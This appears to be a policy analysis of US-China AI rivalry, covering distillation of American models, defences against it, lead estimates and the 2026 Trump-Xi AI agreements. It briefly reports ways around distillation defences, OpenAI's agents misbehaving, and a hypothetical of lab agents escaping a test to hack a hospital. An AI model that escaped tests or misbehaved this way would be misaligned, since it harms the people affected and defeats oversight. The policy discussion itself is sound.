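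The best independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) also reviewed Chinese papers and concluded that the most valuable ability to distill is step-by-step reasoning, which is the most expensive to build.

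These papers show that Chinese researchers openly distilled American models, but they don't confirm the secret campaigns that Anthropic describes, which are thousands of times larger.

China's embassy called the accusations about Kimi K3 entirely unfounded (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Several leading Chinese labs make a narrower denial, disputing that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Some American experts agree. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology, told a House committee that the campaigns were serious but did not fully explain Chinese progress, and pointed to research published by Chinese labs that American researchers recognise as original.

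### What the law says

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. Google researchers described the technique in a well-known 2015 paper, and developers use it every day. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, gives the example of Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models for their own purposes. A report from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" and objects to Americans calling it theft.

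American labs treat unauthorised distillation as a breach of their terms of service, as Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, explained to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A breach of contract is a much weaker basis for government action than theft. Copyright doesn't help the labs much either, since American law doesn't protect text without a human author. Using fraudulent accounts may be easier to prosecute than training on a model's outputs.

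According to Hindustan Times, few Chinese researchers think it is wrong to train on American models, because the American labs built those models from internet data they took for free. This is a fair reply to the labs' moral complaint, but it doesn't address their security argument, which would apply even if OpenAI and Anthropic had paid for all of that data.

One argument against distillation is that a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A lab that wants Claude's coding skill has no reason to collect examples of Claude refusing to help with a bioweapon. But the lab could add its own safeguards, so the argument is partly a criticism of Chinese safety practice that would apply wherever the training data came from.

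### How many months is distillation worth?

The most widely cited estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a longer American lead. As ChinaTalk sets it out, it has three steps:

- The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
- Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
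- Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this on the limited evidence available, such as the experiments with R1.

The result is a gap of 6.5 months, close to what most people measure. If every doubling of compute is again worth the same number of months, recovering half the lead is like having four times as many chips. A four-fold gain fits Epoch AI's guess that distillation saves a lab several-fold in compute. Dividing the American compute advantage, *R*, by the gain from distillation, *m*, in the formula used for the chip controls gives a gap of

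13 × log(*R*/*m*) / log(16) months

The table changes one number at a time. The last row uses Parrack's estimate of the compute advantage.

| Assumption | *R* | *m* | Gap without distillation | Gap with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's estimate | 16 | 4 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Distillation helps less | 16 | 2 | 13 months | 9.75 months |
| Distillation helps more | 16 | 8 | 13 months | 3.25 months |
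| Smaller compute advantage | 9 | 4 | 10.3 months | 3.8 months |

The gap predicted in the last row is much shorter than most measured gaps. If America's advantage is nine-fold and the gap is 6.5 months, Chinese labs are recovering only 3.8 months from all sources, so distillation accounts for at most that much.

IFP's estimate also credits distillation with the entire 6.5-month difference between the 13-month gap expected from compute and the measured gap. But if better engineering alone made Chinese labs twice as efficient as American ones, it would account for 3.25 of those months, leaving only 3.25 for distillation. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs are more efficient, because labs with more chips can run more experiments. But it notes that American labs pay high prices for new datasets and practice environments, which Chinese labs can buy for less some months later. Chinese labs would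 still benefit from those discounts if distillation stopped.

The measured gap may also be too small. ChinaTalk adds about two months to it because American labs use their best models internally before releasing them. If the true gap is 8.5 months, only 4.5 of the 13 months remain to be explained.

The Institute for Progress uses different numbers in the report containing its 23 recommendations. It says America has ten times China's compute and an eight-month lead, and that stopping distillation would add about seven months, for a total of 15. The formula above gives only 10.8 months for a ten-fold compute advantage. In both estimates, distillation roughly halves the lead, but they start from different premises. The seven months is also a "US industry estimate", so it may come from companies that want the government to act.

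Other estimates are slightly lower. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, thinks that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The internal DeepSeek estimate reported in November also put the current gap at three to six months, rising to nine without distillation. Those figures imply that distillation shortens the gap by three to six months. The gap would take time to widen, because Chinese labs would keep the models and data they already had.

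### What the new defences have done

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning that their models write out before answering, and have improved their detection of distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90–99% less data as a result. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

If a 99% cut applied evenly to the 180 million messages in Anthropic's September report, distillers would still have 1.8 million, more than twice the 800,000 examples used to train DeepSeek's small model. A 90% cut would leave 18 million. The remaining messages might be worth less without the reasoning, so the loss to Chinese labs could be larger or smaller than the percentage cut. Anthropic can also count only the messages it detects, so distillers getting better at hiding would look like a decline in distillation. OpenAI's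 figure comes from a test and doesn't show what Chinese labs can do.

Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards. Researchers have already trained a model to fill in plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models trained on that reasoning improved a great deal. *The Distillation Game*, a study of such defences, found that strong distillation remains difficult to stop, and recommends testing defences against copiers who adapt.

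Hiding a model's reasoning helps most when the answer reveals little about how the model reached it, as in a mathematics problem whose answer is a single number. It helps much less with coding agents. Claude has to show the customer which files it is changing and which tests it is running, because most of that work happens on the customer's own computer. A lab copying Claude can check whether the code works and train on it without seeing the reasoning. In ChinaTalk's view, Chinese labs have copied most in coding, which may be the most dangerous area because the same skills help with hacking and with building better AI.

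The defences could cost Anthropic 5–7% of its revenue. On annualized revenue of $65 billion, that would be $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion a year, about what Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax together earn from AI. Anthropic may consider this worthwhile if it keeps cheap imitations off the market. The defences also affect customers. Anthropic now charges for requests that Claude refuses because it suspects distillation, so companies that are wrongly flagged pay for requests that go unanswered. Developers who used to read the model's reasoning to find out why it made a mistake now have less information to work with.

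### Sanctions and information sharing

On 23 July 2026 Bessent wrote that when Chinese firms' covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". American companies need a licence to export to anyone on the Entity List. The leading Chinese labs already have trouble buying advanced American chips, so a listing would have the most additional effect on those that depend on other American technology.

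American officials raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against theft, but promised nothing specific. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, one person told Reuters. The threat of sanctions has at least made developers uncertain before any have been imposed.

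Anthropic wants a law that would treat industrial-scale distillation as severely as breaches of the chip controls, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. IFP's proposals are more modest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information about distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but working together risks breaking competition law. A bill in Congress would give them a defence if someone sued. IFP wants courts to dismiss such cases promptly, because companies may not share anything if they can use the defence only after long and expensive litigation. It also wants CAISI to help write common safeguards. Without them, a distiller blocked by Anthropic could turn to the American lab with the weakest protection.

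*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. IFP's figures make that plausible. But if distillation only doubles what Chinese labs get from their chips, it narrows the gap by about three months, and a heavy penalty would achieve less than its supporters expect.

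### Costs to users, research and trust

Access bans do less harm to ordinary people in China because they can use Doubao and DeepSeek, which are cheap or free. For a student who wants help with an essay, the difference between these and the banned models may hardly matter. It matters more to a programmer or scientist whose work is at the limit of what models can do. The ownership rule also affects people whose only connection with China is their employer's shareholders.

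Measures against distillation also burden other researchers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because distillers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives outside scientists of evidence they use to study how models reach their answers.

Trust is harder to measure. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. Even if its methods are accurate, a Chinese scientist in Europe with a legitimate account might reasonably wonder how a company would interpret her unusual pattern of use.

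The bans leave published research alone. But if Chinese labs responded by publishing less, American labs would lose ideas that they can now copy.

### Slower rivals or more independent ones?

ByteDance has already stopped distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese technology site LatePost, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that distillation would at best let the company keep closing the gap, and that it would be hard to overtake anyone that way. He accepted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result of the decision. The Information reported instead that the company stopped to avoid angering the White House. Both reasons may be true.

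AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares distillation to the Soviet Union's attempts to copy American computer chips exactly, which left it permanently behind. On this view, Anthropic is helping China by forcing Chinese labs to learn to innovate. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained on o1's answers similarly warned that too much distillation could stifle original work.

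Distilling a model doesn't stop a lab from doing its own research, which weakens the comparison. DeepSeek developed new and efficient model designs during the same years it is accused of copying. Epoch AI notes that catching up can make it easier to overtake later, since a lab near the frontier needs only one good idea of its own to take the lead.

Independence also takes more compute, which Chinese labs lack, because a lab that stops distilling has to use its own compute on the failed attempts that its American rival used to make. By IFP's reasoning, a fully independent Chinese lab with a sixteenth of the compute would be 13 months behind. Bans would therefore slow Chinese labs for as long as America keeps its advantage in chips. If China closed the chip gap in the 2030s, labs that had spent years learning to train without American help would be stronger competitors than labs that had kept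 relying on it.

The two policies also reinforce each other, because a lab with few chips has to train smaller student models, which learn less from the same teacher. Rostoum, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that America can't win just by restricting China and also has to invest in its own talent, computing power and infrastructure. That fits the arithmetic, in which doubling America's compute adds as many months to the lead as halving what China gains from distillation.

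ByteDance can afford to sell a weaker model for a while because its other businesses pay for the research. MiniMax and Moonshot can't do so for as long. If the defences against distillation work, these startups are likely to fall behind first, and China's AI industry could end up concentrated in the few large companies with enough money and chips to train models without it.

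## What would happen if American labs slowed down

Chinese labs learn so much from American ones that an American slowdown would probably slow them too. Nobody knows by how much, so it is unclear how long American labs could go slowly before China caught up. An agreement with China would make this uncertainty matter less, but in 2026 the two governments agreed only to hold talks, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions.

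### Limits on research and delays in release

A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down American labs would put the American lead at less risk than many people think. It examines the assumption, often made by people who oppose slowing down, that Chinese labs would carry on at the same rate and eventually take the lead. It argues that the lower risk strengthens the case for regulating American labs without waiting for China.

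The analysis covers two policies. One is to limit what goes into research by capping the labs' computing power or restricting their use of AI to automate AI research. The other is to delay releases by having labs test each finished model for longer before selling it. This isn't pacing, because capability inside the labs would grow as fast as before.

Limits on research would shrink America's lead but, according to ChinaTalk, probably wouldn't eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the one before, so a lab that gives up a large share of its chips loses a smaller share of its progress. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart but does research only about 1.9 times as fast, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. If the same relationship holds for cuts, a lab that halved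 its research computing would keep about 70% of its speed, and it would have to give up almost three-quarters of that computing to fall to half speed.

Release delays work differently. If an American lab finished a model in January but released it in September instead of March, Chinese labs would have to wait six more months to collect the model's answers. ChinaTalk suggests that if following American work is worth about six months to China, a six-month delay might leave the balance between the two countries much as it was. The true gap might even grow, since the American lab could use the unreleased model to build the next one.

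The gap between publicly available models would look smaller, though. By August, Chinese models might match every model American labs were selling, and anyone who measured the gap by release dates would report that China had caught up. Officials who already worry about China would then have to take the labs' word that they had better models they hadn't released.

### How long a lead would last

A simple calculation shows how much depends on China's response. The numbers are only an illustration. The American lead is 7 months, measured in months of progress at the normal pace. American progress falls to a fraction *r* of that pace, and a share *d* of the slowing passes to China. If both are 0.5, America makes half a month of progress each month and China makes three-quarters. In general, the lead shrinks each month by

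(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*) months

At half pace (*r* = 0.5), the results are:

| Share of the slowing that passes to China (*d*) | Monthly loss of lead | How long the lead lasts | Total delay to American progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 0.25 | 0.375 months | about 19 months | about 9 months |
| 0.5 | 0.25 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 0.75 | 0.125 months | 56 months | 28 months |

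The last column shows the extra time American labs would have gained by the time China drew level. It equals 7/(1 − *d*), whatever the value of *r*, so a mild slowdown can last longer than a severe one but gains the same extra time. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety research. With a 7-month lead, America could gain one year only if *d* were at least 0.42, and two years only if it were at least 0.71. At those minimum values, it would use up its whole lead.

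### How closely China would follow

There is good evidence that *d* is above zero. AI Under Heaven reports that Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model with new abilities. American labs also influence which problems Chinese labs work on. A source told the newsletter that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. At the time, DeepSeek was also considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design.

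mtslive, in *America First*, draws the same conclusion from what American labs say about distillation. If Chinese labs depend on American models for their progress, they won't necessarily overtake when those models stop improving so quickly. A slowdown might then delay dangerous Chinese models as well as American ones.

A rough value for *d* comes from ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't fast-follow. If American progress stopped completely and Chinese labs needed 13.5 months to catch up instead of 7, *d* would be about 0.48. That is probably too high, at least at first, because Chinese labs could keep learning from American models already on sale.

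The value of a slowdown also depends on which kind of work it delays. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution distinguishes between pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities and needs many chips, and post-training, which refines it for particular tasks. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that he expects the loss of American outputs to affect post-training first, and therefore the smaller updates that labs release between flagship models. By that reasoning, an American slowdown might delay a Chinese lab's next update but not the large pretraining run it has already planned.

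*d* would probably fall as Chinese labs approached the frontier, because they would have far less to copy at one month behind than at seven. A lab seven months behind faces mostly problems that others have already solved, and it can often study their solutions. ByteDance has already stopped distilling other companies' models, so a slowdown at Anthropic would affect it less than it once would have.

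Stronger defences against distillation would also reduce *d*, but they would lengthen the lead. With a 13.5-month lead and *d* at zero, America could delay its progress by 13.5 months, almost as long as with a 7-month lead and *d* at 0.5. Blocking the copying would mean that the plan no longer depended on a guess about how China responds, but the longer lead would take time to develop.

Chinese labs may also slow down for domestic reasons. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, recalls in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out rules for generative AI. Approval has since become more like registration, but Bessent's claim that "China won't pause" is too simple, because the Chinese government has already made labs wait once.

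### Theft, automation and revenue

The calculation assumes that Chinese labs can't take the lead by stealing American models. If spies copied the weights of an unreleased model, China would get the whole model without the work of distilling it. Delaying releases could make this worse, because the best models would stay on the labs' computers for longer before release. Parrack doesn't think the leading labs are on course to protect themselves against a foreign government, but he treats this as a reason to go slowly, because the labs could improve their security in the extra time, though they would have to actually do it. A lab running at half speed would also take longer to rebuild a lead lost to theft.

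Automated research is a harder problem because the formula can account for China slowing down but not speeding up. If Chinese labs used AI to accelerate their research to 1.5 times the normal pace while American limits held American labs to half the normal pace, the lead would shrink by one month every month and disappear after seven months.

Parrack argues that automated researchers need chips, and that America has nine times as many as China. If China devoted half of its computing power to research, America could match it and still have about 17 times as much left for everything else as China would (8.5 units against 0.5, counting China's total as 1). America could also lift its limits if it noticed in time that China was speeding up.

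That ratio compares whole countries, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power when American companies can't. If five American companies split the American total equally, each would have 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project. Each company's research would be only about 35% faster than the Chinese project's, by the square-root relationship. America's advantage would then depend on whether its companies could work together, which competition law makes difficult.

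American labs would also lose revenue if they had fewer new models to sell, but ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese labs. Many customers would keep using the model they had. Chinese labs also have too few chips to serve many more people, and Zhipu had to stop selling its coding product for this reason. Customers could still run Chinese open-weight models through American cloud companies, which would keep much of the money in the United States. The loss would matter most if only one American lab slowed down, since its customers could switch to another American lab.

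Parrack goes further and argues that a slower pace might not lose any time. Failed training runs, pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and it has had to tell more than 100 organisations about its agents' misbehaviour. Working more steadily might have prevented some of these setbacks. But preventing all of them would have saved a few months at most, and Amodei is asking for a year or two.

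### What Trump and Xi agreed

If both countries slowed down together, the value of *d* would matter much less. Neither of the agreements Trump and Xi reached in the autumn of 2026 provides for a joint slowdown. On 24 September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But officials from the two countries had just held a dialogue on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Fortune, 2026).

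The main American record of the visit is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists its AI commitments as a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The White House also said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese government confirmed the incident channel, and both sides promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

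In Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents discussed military uses of AI. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. The second statement is narrower, because an army could let software choose a single target for a drone without calling it a major action. No written statement from the meeting contains the pledge of human control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

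The Chinese account was more general. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", the state news agency Xinhua reported (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had already made a narrower promise, that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

| Agreement | What the two sides settled | What they left open |
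|---|---|---|
| Incident channel, September | Each government can contact the other about AI incidents | Which incidents count, and what each side must report |
| Dialogue, September | Officials will discuss AI's risks and benefits | Any limit on how labs train or release models |
| Human control, November (Bessent's account) | People stay involved in military decisions that use AI | A written text, the meaning of "major", and any way to check |

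The incident channel could still keep Washington from mistaking an accident for a state attack, for example if agents from a Chinese lab escaped a test and broke into an American hospital's network. But two months after the summit, the governments had agreed only "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China doubts that Beijing would use such a channel when it mattered most. She thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information after a major AI incident (Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*).

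Neither president has shown any interest in binding limits on AI development. In Shenzhen, Trump said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said "we have to be careful".

### Why an agreement would be hard to check

During the Cold War, American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos. A promise about AI is harder to check because most of what matters happens inside computers. With the Shenzhen pledge, for example, a foreign observer can't tell whether an officer studied a target for ten minutes or pressed "approve" after two seconds, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides define which decisions must stay with people.

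Inspectors checking compliance with a limit on the pace of development could at least measure a data centre's electricity use and count its chips. They would also need to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model, run experiments or answer customers' questions.

A rule that covered only giant pretraining runs would be the simplest to enforce, because those runs occupy many linked chips for a long time, but it would leave out most of the labs' computing. SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimates that pretraining used 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and projects a share of 7% by late 2026. Post-training and experiments would be harder to regulate because labs can more easily divide them among separate sites.

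Technology can help with some of this. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it had deployed a way to track its chips' location, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. But knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing, and Nvidia can't track chips that Huawei makes. Inspectors would learn far more from the training code, but they would also see the methods that each country most wants to hide from the other.

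If both countries agreed to slow down, America could accept slower detection of cheating than China could, because it has a lead to lose before it falls behind. Suppose both promised to work at half pace and China secretly returned to full speed. America's 7-month lead would shrink by half a month each month, so if inspectors discovered the cheating after four months, America would still be five months ahead. If America cheated for four months, China would fall from seven months behind to nine. China's negotiators would therefore have good reason to ask for stricter checks on American labs than Americans needed on Chinese ones.

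### Would a longer lead bring China to the table?

Anthropic and Bessent think China will cooperate more readily if America is well ahead. A government with no hope of winning may prefer rules to an unrestricted contest. But a joint slowdown would keep China in second place, which becomes less acceptable to China as the gap grows. If America had a long lead, its officials might also see little reason to offer China anything in return.

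Chinese officials publicly object to negotiating from such a position. After the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, part of a paid Chinese supplement. Xi told Trump that competition should be a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, without winners and losers (Financial Express' *US-China talks*). A country that is behind would naturally prefer that description, but the description doesn't suggest that Beijing would accept a permanent American lead in exchange for an agreement.

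The 2026 meetings don't settle the question. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November, and most estimates that year put the gap at four to eight months. Their officials also discussed distillation in July, when Kimi K3 made the gap look like weeks. So China was willing to talk both when it seemed weeks behind and when it seemed months behind.

A much larger change in the lead would be a better test, and the new limits on renting chips may produce one. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that the limits could add about six months to the American lead if the Commerce Department enforces them. If Beijing then offered to limit its own labs in exchange for relief, that would be some evidence for Anthropic and Bessent's view, while ending the dialogue and spending more on Huawei would be evidence against it.

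### Does hostile language keep China away?

The rival claim is that calling China a grave danger makes cooperation less likely. Falcucci makes this argument about Amodei's essay in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*. He cites a study that found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating with it against a common threat. He doesn't name the study or give the size of the effect, and he notes that it examined the public rather than the leaders who make the decisions.

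Leaders seem to tolerate a good deal of hostility. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, his administration sanctioned Chinese companies and accused Chinese entities of stealing AI on an "industrial scale". Forty-eight hours before he landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a California mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). The summit still went ahead. In September, less than two weeks after Chinese state media condemned Amodei's essay, Xi travelled to Washington and agreed to the incident channel. Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials shortly after warning that nothing would matter if China won.

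Hostile language may do more damage in America than in China. A president can agree to a hotline on his own, but a treaty that limited American labs would need support in the Senate, and senators answer to voters. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, told Transformer that in Washington people can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Politicians who have used the Chinese threat to win support for chip controls or data centres might struggle to persuade the same voters to trust a Chinese promise.

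Politer language wouldn't resolve the main disagreement. Schaefer says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Even without the hostile language in his essay, Amodei would still be asking China to accept tighter chip controls before it joined a slowdown. Falcucci thinks those controls may be sound policy, but he would start negotiations from what both countries stand to lose, as in the Cold War talks on limiting nuclear weapons.

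### Talks and chip controls at the same time

The new chip rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. Beijing had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but its account of the meeting didn't mention chips. This is good evidence that China will discuss AI incidents and military control while America restricts its access to computing power. Chip controls and dialogue both advanced in the same year, which counts against the claim that Washington must choose between controls and any dialogue at all.

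It is much weaker evidence about a slowdown, because China gives up almost nothing by having a hotline, which could help it in a crisis, but would sacrifice a great deal by limiting its labs. Xi also had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, since China was hosting a regional summit and its trade truce with America was due to expire on 10 January 2027. He may have been less worried about chips than Washington expected, since Beijing had already discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200.

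The American commitment to the controls is uncertain too. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them firmly, and predicts something in between. If Washington trades its controls away, it could ask China for a verified slowdown in return. If it instead traded them for soybean purchases or rare earths, it would have less to offer for a Chinese slowdown later.
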